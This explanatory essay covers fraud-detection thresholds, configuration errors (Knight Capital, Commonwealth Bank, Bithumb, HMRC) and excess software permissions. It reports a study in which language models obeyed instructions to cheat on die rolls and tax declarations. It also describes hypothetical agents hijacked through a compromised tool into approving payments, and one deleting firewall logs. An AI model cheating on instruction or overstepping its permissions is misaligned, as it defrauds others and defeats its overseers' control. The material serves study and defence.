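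Suppose the retailer looks at 1,000 such claims and finds that only 80 were improper. The true probability is then 0.08, so paying a claim costs £3.20 on average and stopping it costs £9.20. Stopping all 1,000 costs £6,000 more than paying them. The model may still be good at ranking claims from least to most suspicious. If so, the retailer can keep it and move the cut-off to the score at which one claim in five proves improper. A fraud score from 0 to 100 bought from a supplier must be checked in the same way and converted to a probability before the retailer can use it in the formula. The retailer also needs to repeat the check, because a new type of fraud or a rush of honest claims after Christmas can make last year's probabilities wrong. Each check depends on finding out whether claims were improper, which is difficult for those the software has already refused.

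Even with a calibrated score, the threshold should vary between cases if the costs differ. With false alarms still at £10, the threshold is 0.71 for a £4 refund and just under 0.05 for a £200 one. If the retailer used 0.2 throughout, it would stop a £4 claim that had a 30% chance of being improper, at an average cost of £7, to avoid an average loss of £1.20. It would also pay a £200 claim that had a 15% chance of being improper, accepting an average loss of £30 to avoid an average cost of £8.50. The scikit-learn manual's card-fraud example avoids this by basing the cost on the amount of each transaction. However, this method stops many honest customers with expensive orders, since about nineteen out of twenty claims stopped at a probability of 0.05 are proper.

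The harm from a false alarm also varies from person to person. A benefit payment that arrives a fortnight late may be a nuisance to someone with savings and mean eviction for someone without. An average would hide the greater harm to vulnerable people. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia work out in advance which vulnerable groups a compliance programme could affect, and document how it will deal with them.

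### Why most flagged claims are proper

Suppose a supplier offers the retailer a detector that catches 90% of improper claims and raises a false alarm on 5% of proper ones. Only 27% of the claims it flags would be improper, though most managers would expect more than half. Of the retailer's 20,000 daily claims, 400 are improper. The detector would flag 360 of those and 980 of the 19,600 proper claims, for a total of 1,340 flagged claims a day.

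The reason is the base rate, the share of all claims that are in fact improper. Proper claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the others. The same detector gives very different results when the base rate changes:

| Share of all claims that are improper | Improper claims flagged | Proper claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are improper |
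|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 67% |
| 2% | 360 | 980 | 27% |
| 1% | 180 | 990 | 15% |

At the retailer's base rate of 2%, the average probability of fraud among flagged claims is just above the 0.2 threshold. Stopping all of them would cost £11,400 a day, made up of £9,800 for false alarms and £1,600 for the 40 misses, compared with £16,000 for paying every claim. At a base rate of 1%, stopping them would cost £10,700 and paying every claim only £8,000. The retailer should then stop using the flag as a reason to refuse, even though the detector works as well as before. The saving at 2% also depends on counting each false alarm at £10. The software would stop the claims of 980 honest customers every day, and if they all gave up their claims, their combined loss would be far greater than the fraud.

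The base rate also falls when someone has already dealt with the worst cases. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, staff had reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each year, and these had probably accounted for most of the overpayments. The files left for automation were likely to contain a smaller share of real debts, so the success rates of the earlier reviews would have been a poor guide to Robodebt's.

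### Cost, staff capacity and law

Some organisations set the threshold by review capacity instead of costs. The retailer's twelve checkers can review 600 claims a day, so a manager might send them the 600 with the highest scores. If the 600th has a score of 0.35, the software pays every claim between 0.2 and 0.35, although stopping them would be cheaper. On a day with twice as many claims, the cut-off might rise to 0.5, and the software would pay some claims that it would have sent to a checker the day before. On a quiet day, the checkers review claims that there is little reason to doubt. A manager can recognise a threshold set this way because the number of flags stays the same while the cut-off score changes.

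Limited capacity can also protect people from a bad rule. When staff had to open each file before the department claimed a debt, a faulty assumption about income could affect only a limited number of people a year. Robodebt removed this limit through automation and applied the assumption to hundreds of thousands of people.

The law may set conditions that no threshold can satisfy. Under the Federal Court's 2021 declarations, a debt decision is invalid if it relied solely on averaging and officials had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant amount each fortnight. Pursuing only the largest discrepancies would not have supplied that evidence. Software misapplies legal rules when programmers copy a number from a statute without the condition attached to it, or when the software is not updated after the statute changes, as happened with Australia's payment cancellations after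 April 2022.

Such errors show up when people appeal and win, so an organisation should track how many appealed decisions are overturned. The number of appeals is much less informative. The Federal Court described many of the people pursued under Robodebt as marginalised or vulnerable, and poorly placed to understand or challenge the basis of the debts. A low appeal rate among such people may only mean that they did not know they could object, or could not face the paperwork, so the organisation also needs to check some decisions that nobody contested.

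When these ways of setting a threshold conflict, the law has to come first, because saving money does not justify an unlawful decision. Costs can then determine which lawful decision is best. Capacity should come last. If there are too few staff, someone senior should decide openly which claims will go unchecked, so that the queue manager doesn't make that choice by changing the threshold.

### Adding a band for review

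A single cut-off makes the software treat a claim with a probability of 0.21 the same as one with a probability of 0.95. Many organisations instead use three bands, where the software approves low-scoring claims, refuses high-scoring ones, and sends the rest to a person.

The same arithmetic gives the two boundaries. Suppose a review costs the retailer £3 in staff time and always reaches the right answer. Paying without review costs *p* × £40 on average, which is more than £3 when *p* is above 0.075. Refusing without review costs (1 − *p*) × £10 on average, which is more than £3 when *p* is below 0.7. The software should therefore pay below 0.075, refuse above 0.7, and send everything in between to a checker. If a review cost more than £8, the middle band would disappear, because £8 is the most an unreviewed decision can cost on average when the software picks the cheaper option.

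Real checkers make mistakes, which narrows the review band, but a shortage of checkers is probably the more common problem. If the retailer sent all 1,340 flagged claims to checkers who can handle 600 a day, 740 would be left over every day. The handling of those claims would then matter more than where the boundaries are. If the software refuses any claim that has waited fourteen days, it will refuse most of the claims meant for review, including honest ones. If it pays them instead, fraudsters benefit. The retailer can detect this by measuring what share of claims in the review band are closed by the time limit.

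Robodebt nominally had something like a middle band, because it invited recipients to explain a discrepancy. But recipients had to do the reviewing and find the evidence themselves, so the people most likely to miss a letter or lose old payslips were also the most likely to end up with a false debt.

### Giving the software a rule or a goal

A manager who sets a threshold has to write down what the software should do. With an AI agent, the manager can instead set a goal, such as "keep refund losses down without upsetting customers", and let the agent choose how to reach it. This is convenient for the manager, who may not know what the rule should be, but it also lets them avoid saying which actions they would allow.

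In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether the form of an instruction affects how much cheating people ask for. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. Another group told a machine which number to report for each possible roll, and about 75% were honest. A third group chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, and about 50% were honest. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% gave an honest instruction.

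In a repeat with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, about half did, and the percentages among them were similar. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without spelling out the lie.

In a further experiment, which looked at those who receive the instructions, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for 975 other people and several language models to carry out. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. The models were more likely than people to obey an instruction to cheat fully. Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the models complied about 60% of the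 time. Across the two experiments, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction. An organisation that relies on such warnings has to write one for each task, so it has to foresee each kind of cheating.

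The 15% figure can't be assumed to hold in a refund department. Reporting a six every time earned 60 cents, about 25 cents more than an honest participant could expect, and the participant kept the money. A refund manager handles much larger sums, usually on an employer's behalf, with colleagues who may object and a job to lose. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out social factors such as the chance to collude. The dial may also have encouraged dishonesty, since only one of its seven settings was for accuracy alone, though the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead. The models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. However, earlier research has linked cheating in the die-roll task to real behaviour such as fare-dodging. The comparison between groups is also more reliable than any single percentage, because the researchers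 assigned people at random and found the groups in the same order twice.

The retailer can expect a milder version of the same problem. Few managers would write a rule that says "refuse customers who are unlikely to complain". But a manager might well tell an agent to cut refund costs by a tenth, and the agent could meet that target by refusing those customers. Anyone who read the configuration would see what was wrong with the written rule, but to discover what the agent was doing, someone would have to examine its decisions and notice who it was refusing.

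However, a written rule is easier to judge only if the right people read it. Robodebt used a precise rule, dividing a year's income by 26, but the proposal that the Cabinet committee approved left the division out. The Royal Commission recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. A retailer could do the same on a small scale by letting an AI agent gather the evidence on a claim, keeping the decision to pay in a written rule, and showing that rule to the staff who take calls from refused customers.

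## Checking a configuration before it takes effect

A carefully chosen rule can still cause losses if someone enters it incorrectly. The retailer's refund software is supposed to hold any claim with a fraud probability above 0.2, a threshold the retailer calculated from the costs of misses and false alarms. An employee updating the settings types 2.0 instead. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the software stops holding claims and pays them all.

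At 0.2 the software flagged 1,340 claims a day, of which 360 were improper. Assume that the checkers, or the fourteen-day limit for sending proof, used to stop all 360. The retailer now pays them, which costs it £14,400 a day, or £432,000 over thirty days. Its service figures improve over the same period, because the review queue empties, the average refund arrives sooner, and 980 honest customers a day no longer have reason to complain that their claims were held.

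The employee changed the system's configuration, meaning the values, lists and switches that control it, together with the version of the program on each machine. A wrong number is the simplest kind of configuration error, but investigators have documented several others in detail.

### Four errors and how they happened

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of old code left on its computers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the details. Knight's router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges. Knight rewrote part of the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on August 1. The new code reused a flag, an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but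 never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the share counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was filled, and it did not retest the function.

From July 27, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server and nobody checked. When the programme opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so the same flag now started it there, and even more orders went out. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

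A reporting program at Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, missed large cash deposits because its search lacked a transaction code. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. In 2012 the bank introduced machines that count deposited cash and credit it immediately. The program searched for two transaction codes to find the large deposits, then filed the reports. According to the agreed statement of facts attached to Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), the bank gave certain deposits a third code, 5000, in November 2012 to stop an error message that appeared in online banking after some cash deposits, but nobody added that code to the search.

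As a result, the bank failed to report 53,506 transactions on time over almost three years. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), these made up about 95% of the machines' reportable transactions and were worth A$624.7 million. About A$17.5 million of that was connected with money-laundering syndicates that the police were pursuing. The bank discovered the gap only when AUSTRAC asked about two deposits it could not find. The A$700 million penalty also covered other failures.

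On February 6, 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to share 620,000 won, about $400, among 249 winners of a promotion. Financial News (2026) reports that someone entered the unit as bitcoin, and the exchange credited its customers with 620,000 bitcoins. These were worth roughly 60 trillion won, and Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). Its chief executive, Lee Jae-won, confirmed in parliament that the system could in theory have credited 10 million. Five days after the payout, Bithumb had not recovered 1,788 bitcoins that recipients had sold, and had bought replacements with its own funds. It later paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation, according to The Korea Times (2026).

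HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, removed a check that had been protecting people who claimed child benefit, which is paid mostly to UK residents. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC used Home Office records of air travel to find claimants who might have moved abroad. The records show intended journeys, so someone who cancelled a holiday can appear to have emigrated. Experienced staff therefore looked each person up in PAYE, the payroll tax system, and dropped anyone who still seemed to be working in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the experienced staff were not available in time when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, and that HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A written answer published by UK Parliament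 (2025) gives a shorter explanation, that HMRC left the check out "in order to streamline the process".

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Bringing back a simpler payroll check was enough on its own to lead HMRC to restore 5,327 payments. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reports in a letter to a parliamentary committee that by late July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. Among those in Northern Ireland, where people may fly out locally and return by road from the Republic, 744 out of 826 were eligible. HMRC told the auditors that staff made every decision to suspend, so these were not automated decisions in the strict sense. But the computer match determined which cases staff opened, and opening a case meant suspending the payment.

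### Checking ranges and units

A range check tests whether a new value falls within set limits. A settings page that accepts only probabilities between 0 and 1 would reject 2.0 without human review. It would still accept 0.02 or 0.9, either of which could be a mistake. The retailer could tighten the limits to 0.1 and 0.4 and require a written reason for any value outside them.

This check would have stopped Bithumb's payout, which was fifteen times larger than all the bitcoin the exchange held. A limit on the number alone would not have been enough, because 620,000 was the correct figure in won. The software needed to check the unit as well, or convert the total to won and compare it with the promotion's budget. *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), from South Korea's Financial Services Commission, sets out new requirements,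 including automatic blocking of any payout that does not match the planned unit and quantity. Inspectors had found that most of the country's five major exchanges had inadequate controls over payments that staff enter by hand.

Range checks would not have helped the other three organisations. Knight set its flag to "yes", which was a valid value, and HMRC did not enter a wrong number. Commonwealth Bank's 5000 was also a valid code. The bank needed a completeness check, in which the software compares the codes in use with the codes in the search and rejects any new code that nobody has classified. A similar check for blank fields would have helped with another of the bank's errors. When it merged data from two systems in 2012, the field that separates personal from commercial accounts stayed empty for 778,370 accounts, and monitoring rules that depended on the field did not always work.

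### Asking a second person to approve

A second approver can catch plausible mistakes that a range check misses, but only if they have something to compare the entry with. If the retailer's finance director sees "Threshold: 2.0" and a button marked "Approve", she may assume that the figure is a percentage. It would be safer for her to type the threshold she agreed to without seeing the first entry, and for the software to reject the change if the two differ. If each person independently mistypes one entry in 200, both will mistype the same threshold only about once in 40,000 changes, and the error will get through only if they make the same mistake.

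The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have found the missed server and prevented the disaster. The reviewer would have needed a list of all eight servers and the version running on each, because checking only the technician's seven installations would have shown nothing wrong.

Bithumb once had such a safeguard, but Lee told parliament that a step requiring several approvals had dropped out during a system upgrade. Two days after the payout, the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) called for inspections of whether exchanges had multiple verification. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident* reports that the central bank later recommended double-checks for input errors. An approval step is part of the configuration, so an upgrade can remove it again.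 After each upgrade, an exchange should try to make a tiny payment without approval and confirm that the system refuses it.

At Commonwealth Bank, an approver would probably have passed the new code, because it was meant to fix an error message and did. At HMRC, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check, and believed they were entitled to do so. An internal audit later found that such decisions had been made at the wrong level, without enough scrutiny. The scheme had no single senior owner, and its staff had not consulted HMRC's customer experience specialists about the letters to claimants. More approvers from the same team would have added little. HMRC needed someone with authority over the scheme who would also have to answer for wrongly suspended payments.

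Approval also covers only the changes that someone proposes. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous twelve months, but the expanded scheme looked back five years, which nobody at HMRC had planned. The longer period made HMRC more likely to query a claim for a child born after the parent's time abroad. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun, partly because the proportion of claimants who matched the travel records had stayed about the same. An automatic comparison of the old and new settings would have shown the change even though nobody had proposed it.

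### Replaying past cases

Replay means running a new configuration on past cases to see which decisions would change. This lets a manager judge the effects of changing a number on a settings page. If the retailer replays one day's 20,000 claims, it gets the following results.

| | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold entered as 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1,340 | 0 |
| Proper claims held | 980 | 0 |
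| Improper claims held | 360 | 0 |
| Improper claims paid | 40 (£1,600) | 400 (£16,000) |

The first row alone reveals the error, and the retailer can fill it in without knowing which claims were improper. The retailer could block any change that raises or lowers the number of flagged claims by more than a quarter until someone explains why. For a smaller change, such as from 0.2 to 0.25, replay lists the claims that the software would newly pay, and a checker can read fifty of them.

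Of the four organisations, HMRC would have gained the most from a replay. Its pilot had investigated 4,183 matches and removed 527 of them, or 13%, because of the payroll check. Running those cases through the new process would have shown HMRC that it was about to suspend payments to all 527. At the same rate, it could have expected about 3,000 such suspensions among 23,794 claimants. The actual number was 5,327, so the replay would have given too low an estimate. The later payroll check was less strict about evidence of employment, and the scheme looked back over a longer period. But even 3,000 avoidable suspensions would have been a strong reason to reconsider.

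Simply replaying old deposits would have wrongly reassured Commonwealth Bank. Deposits from before November 2012 carried the old codes, so the program would have found them and filed every report. To expose the fault, the bank would have had to send the deposits through the whole process again, so that they picked up code 5000 before they reached the search. Replaying orders on a test machine with the new code would also have missed Knight's fault, which was on a live server without that code. Bithumb's payout was a single entry for a new promotion, so there were no earlier decisions to replay, but comparing it with the totals of previous promotions might have worked instead.

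### Running a trial without effect

In a trial run, the new configuration processes live cases alongside the old one, and the software records the new configuration's decisions without carrying them out. This tests the configuration on things that past cases lack, such as new transaction codes and the actual machines. The retailer could run the new threshold for an afternoon, see that it would have held no claims, and correct it before using it to pay any.

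Such a trial would have exposed Knight's fault if it had included all eight servers and some orders with the reused flag. Something close to a trial happened by accident on the morning of August 1, when Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. Starting at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. A planned trial could also miss a fault if nobody is assigned to check the results.

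Commonwealth Bank could have tested the new code with a deposit of A$10,000. If staff had followed the deposit from the machine to the list of reports for AUSTRAC, they would have seen that it never reached the list. A test that ended when online banking displayed the deposit correctly would have missed the error. Bithumb's trial could have been as simple as showing the employee the total payout in won before they confirmed it.

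HMRC could have listed the people whose payments it planned to suspend and asked an experienced colleague to look up a hundred of them in the payroll system. If the later results are a guide, about 22 would have shown signs of a UK job. Since March 2026, HMRC has asked claimants for evidence first and suspended payment only if they do not reply within a month. Claimants still have to answer a letter, but a wrong match no longer stops their payments immediately.

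### Releasing to a small share of cases

Staged release applies a new configuration to a small share of cases before applying it to the rest. Suppose the retailer sends 5% of its claims, or about 42 an hour, to the software with the threshold of 2.0. The retailer would normally expect nearly three of those to be flagged. An hour with no flags could happen by chance about 6% of the time, but the chance of three in a row is below one in 5,000. After three hours, the mistake would have cost about £90, compared with £1,800 if the retailer had released the setting to all claims at once.

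The share released first must also put little money at risk. Bithumb could have paid one winner first and checked the account, but that one payment could have been 2,000 bitcoins, worth about 160 billion won. Knight lost over $2 million for each order that Power Peg handled, so even a small release would have needed a hard cap on trading. Commonwealth Bank could have introduced code 5000 on a few machines first, but that would have helped only if someone had compared the number of reports from those machines with the number from the others.

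Knight installed its code in stages, but the stages tested nothing that depended on the exchange's programme, which did not open until August 1. Customers' orders then reached all eight servers on the same day. If Knight had released the new orders in stages too, sending them to one server at a time, the eighth server would have shown its fault when only it was handling them.

HMRC also started slowly. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then 1,438 in the eighth week and 5,240 in the thirteenth, according to the National Audit Office's weekly figures. If the later payroll results apply equally to the early cases, around 450 of the first 2,000 claimants had evidence of UK employment. HMRC could have found them by mid-September, before most of the suspensions. But it tracked compliance results and losses prevented, and did not directly measure how eligible claimants were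 faring. In mid-October, as phone calls rose, it became aware that it needed to act.

Early results can also mislead. According to the data in Marks's letter, only 8% of the cases that HMRC had closed by December 2025 were ineligible. By February the figure was 41%, because HMRC took longer to confirm that people were ineligible. The scheme would therefore have looked much worse at finding improper claims in December than in February. A small release has to run until the slow cases have finished, or be judged only on a group in which every case is complete.

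HMRC was more careful in the second rollout. It began with 50 enquiries a week, had a separate team check how each one was handled, and phoned claimants to find out whether they understood the forms. Marks reports that almost half of the cases closed by late July 2026 were ineligible, up from 39% in the first rollout. That figure covers only about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries, and the final ineligible share could be higher if eligible people are again the quickest to clear.

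### Setting an expiry date

Organisations often loosen a setting for a good temporary reason and then forget to change it back. The retailer might raise its threshold to 0.5 for a holiday weekend because customers are waiting too long. If the change expires at nine on Tuesday morning, anyone who wants to keep it has to ask again and explain the weekend's losses. Without an expiry date, the retailer relies on somebody remembering that the change was meant to be temporary.

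Knight is the clearest case for expiry dates, because it kept a disused function, Power Peg, on its servers for nine years. If Knight had set a deadline in 2003 for deleting it, the reused flag would have had no old code to activate. A condition would have been more useful to HMRC than a date. HMRC dropped the payroll check because it lacked experienced staff, so it could have allowed the change for a limited number of cases and then stopped the expansion unless those staff had arrived. A six-month expiry date would have come too late. Commonwealth Bank meant its new code to be permanent, and Bithumb entered its payout only once, so an expiry date would not have prevented either error.

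The retailer should replay the setting it plans to return to on the expiry date as well as the temporary one, especially if other parts of the system have changed in between. Knight's staff removed the new code to return to an earlier state, but that state turned out to be the dangerous one.

### What changes with an AI agent

A fixed rule's configuration is mostly numbers and lists. An AI agent's configuration also includes its written instructions, its language model version, and the tools it can call, such as a program that sends refunds. Changing any of these can alter the agent's decisions, so the retailer needs to record all three with every decision and treat a change to any of them as a change to the threshold.

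Range checks don't work on instructions written in ordinary language. If a manager adds "be generous to loyal customers" to the agent's instructions, the software has no value to check, and an approver can only guess how the agent will interpret the phrase. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, obedience to instructions to cheat varied with both the model and the wording of the warning against cheating. This suggests that replacing the model is a real configuration change, even if the instructions stay the same.

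A supplier can also make that change without anyone at the retailer touching a setting, much as HMRC's travel data grew from one year to five. The retailer can ask for a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and replay a standard set of claims every week to detect changes in behaviour. New tools need their own test, because an agent that gains the ability to issue vouchers may start using them to settle claims it used to pass to a checker, even though its instructions have not changed.

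An agent's decisions can also vary between runs, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The agent may pay a doubtful claim on one run and refuse it on the next. If it pays a particular claim in nine runs out of ten, two runs on that claim will disagree 18% of the time, even if nobody has changed anything. A single replay will usually show the claim as paid, without revealing that one in ten customers with the same claim would get nothing.

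The retailer therefore has to measure how often the old configuration gives different decisions on the same claims before comparing it with a new one. Suppose it runs the old configuration twice on 1,000 past claims and gets different decisions on 60. It then compares the old configuration with the new one and finds differences on 140. Random variation would account for about 60 of those, and the update probably caused most of the remaining 80. To find out which claims the update affects, the retailer has to run the doubtful ones many times under each configuration and compare how often the agent pays.

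Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. If the agent makes no serious error in 1,000 independent runs on typical claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 20,000 claims a day, that would be about 60 serious errors daily. To be equally confident of fewer than one a day, the retailer would need over 60,000 runs without a serious error. Replaying the fixed threshold, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same claims, so a threshold of 2.0 would flag none of them in any replay.

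Replaying past cases also tests an agent less completely than it tests a fixed rule. If the old version asked a customer for a receipt and the new one asks for a photograph, the old file contains no reply to the new question. Someone has to invent the customer's answer or stop the replay there. The agent must also use dummy copies of its tools during a replay, or it will send real refunds for old claims. A trial on live claims supplies the missing answers only if the agent can question real customers, and the trial then affects those customers.

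If the agent only summarises the evidence and a fixed rule decides whether to pay, running the stored summaries through the rule again would show exactly which decisions a new threshold changes. The summaries would still vary from run to run, so the retailer would have to test separately how often the agent leaves out or misstates a fact that changes the decision.

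## Limiting permissions and connections

Even when a rule is correct and entered correctly, the software applying it can have far more permissions than it needs. The retailer's refund software should never pay a claim above £200, but its account at the payment provider can send £5,000. This violates the principle of least privilege, which is that a system gets only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them. The retailer loses no money from the excess permission until someone mistypes a limit or steals the account's key.

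### How software gets its permissions

The refund software uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The software logs in with a key, a long string of characters stored in its configuration. The payment provider accepts the key from anyone who presents it, and the key works until someone cancels it.

Outside applications usually connect through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to their account without telling it their password. The user sees the permissions requested, known as scopes, and clicks to allow them. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context AI Incident Means for You* that when a user allows access to a Google account, Google issues the application an access token and a refresh token, which the application keeps on its own servers so that it can act for the user later. An access token typically expires within hours,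 but the application can use the refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again, so a single approval can leave the connection open for years.

An AI agent can also work with the permissions of the employee who starts it. This saves setting up a separate account, but it gives the agent the permissions she holds for her whole job. A finance director may ask an agent only to summarise her inbox, but the same access may let it send messages in her name. If it also has her payment login, it can approve any payment she can.

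### Why broad permissions last

Developers in a hurry ask for broader permissions than their software needs, because people complain quickly when a narrow permission stops the software working, but nobody complains when a permission is too broad. The retailer's £5,000 refund limit might date from when it sold sofas. Lowering it after the retailer stopped selling them would have risked a day of failed refunds for a benefit that no customer or manager would notice.

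Connections can also outlast contracts. When intruders stole access tokens from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, in 2025, the victims included SpyCloud, a former customer. Trend Micro, a security company, infers that nobody properly deactivated SpyCloud's token when the contract ended. This is plausible, because the person who cancels a contract is usually thinking about stopping payments rather than revoking access.

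Researchers can measure excess permissions by comparing what a program is allowed to do with what it does. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues did this for phone apps in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011). They worked out which permission each Android function required, then scanned 940 apps for calls to those functions. About a third of the apps requested permissions they did not need. They found evidence that developers tried to request only what their apps needed but sometimes failed because the documentation was poor.

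Phone apps from 2011 are a weak guide to how many permissions AI agents hold today, and the method used to study them transfers only in part. An app's code contains the calls it can make, but an agent chooses its tools as it runs, so the retailer has to rely on logs. Suppose the refund account has eight permissions and has used three of them in the past ninety days. The other five might be removable, but one may be needed for a report that runs every January, so the retailer can switch each of them off for a while before deleting it.

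Checking logs for unused permissions can also miss permissions that are used but broader than necessary. The refund software sends refunds all day, so its permission to send them looks fully justified, even though no refund has come near the £5,000 limit. The retailer has to compare the largest refund with that limit as well as check which permissions the software uses.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a programmer, named this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging information, and one user gave it the billing file's name. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did,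 so it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler wrote statistics on the company's authority and debugging output on the user's, but the system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Hardy's solution was a capability, a file reference that includes permission to use the file. If users must give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name, they can pass on only the access they already have.

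An AI agent that answers messages from the retailer's customers and can read every order could make the compiler's mistake. A customer who types in a stranger's order number may learn the stranger's address or get a refund on the stranger's parcel. Telling the agent to serve only the account holder is a weak defence, because the customer's message and the retailer's instructions both reach the language model as text. It is safer for the order system to take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's orders to the agent.

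*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical attack on a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, with carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out each action.

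The scenario combines two problems that need different remedies. An attacker who steals an agent's key can use it elsewhere, so it helps if the key expires quickly or works only from the agent's own computer. Neither precaution stops a confused deputy, which uses its own valid key from its usual computer. Giving the agent fewer permissions does help, as does checking each action against the rights of whoever requested it. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to almost everything. If it had been permitted only to install patches, it could not have deleted them, however the employee phrased the request.

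### Salesloft Drift: what one chatbot could read

Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of those companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated a breach of Salesloft's systems. Between March and June 2025, an intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, and downloaded material from it. The intruder then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers.

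Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. The intruder searched this data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025), though fewer may have lost data.

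The intruder needed skill and several months to obtain the tokens. How much each company then lost depended on its token's permissions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had installed Drift so that website visitors could contact it. According to its detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), the stolen credential let the intruder list the types of record in its Salesforce account, count its customers and users, and study how its support teams handled cases. On August 17 the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into support messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of any.

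A chatbot that takes messages from visitors needs to create a support case and perhaps look up who is writing, but there is no obvious reason for it to be able to copy the whole archive. If Drift had only been able to create cases, the intruder could have sent Cloudflare junk messages but could not have copied its old cases. Some customers may have wanted the chatbot to read old cases so that it could answer returning visitors better, and they would have lost that feature.

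The intruder also took tokens for Drift's email product, Drift Email, but these carried narrower permissions. On August 9, the intruder used them to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a "very small number" of Google accounts. Each token opened only a mailbox that someone had deliberately connected to Drift, so the intruder couldn't read the rest of the company's mail.

Okta, which sells login software, used Drift and lost nothing. The intruder tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account, but Okta had set the account to accept that connection only from a list of network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta has a commercial interest in talking about access controls, though this one is a Salesforce setting, not an Okta product. Later in 2025, intruders stole Salesforce tokens from another supplier, Gainsight.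 Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the same controls protected Okta again.

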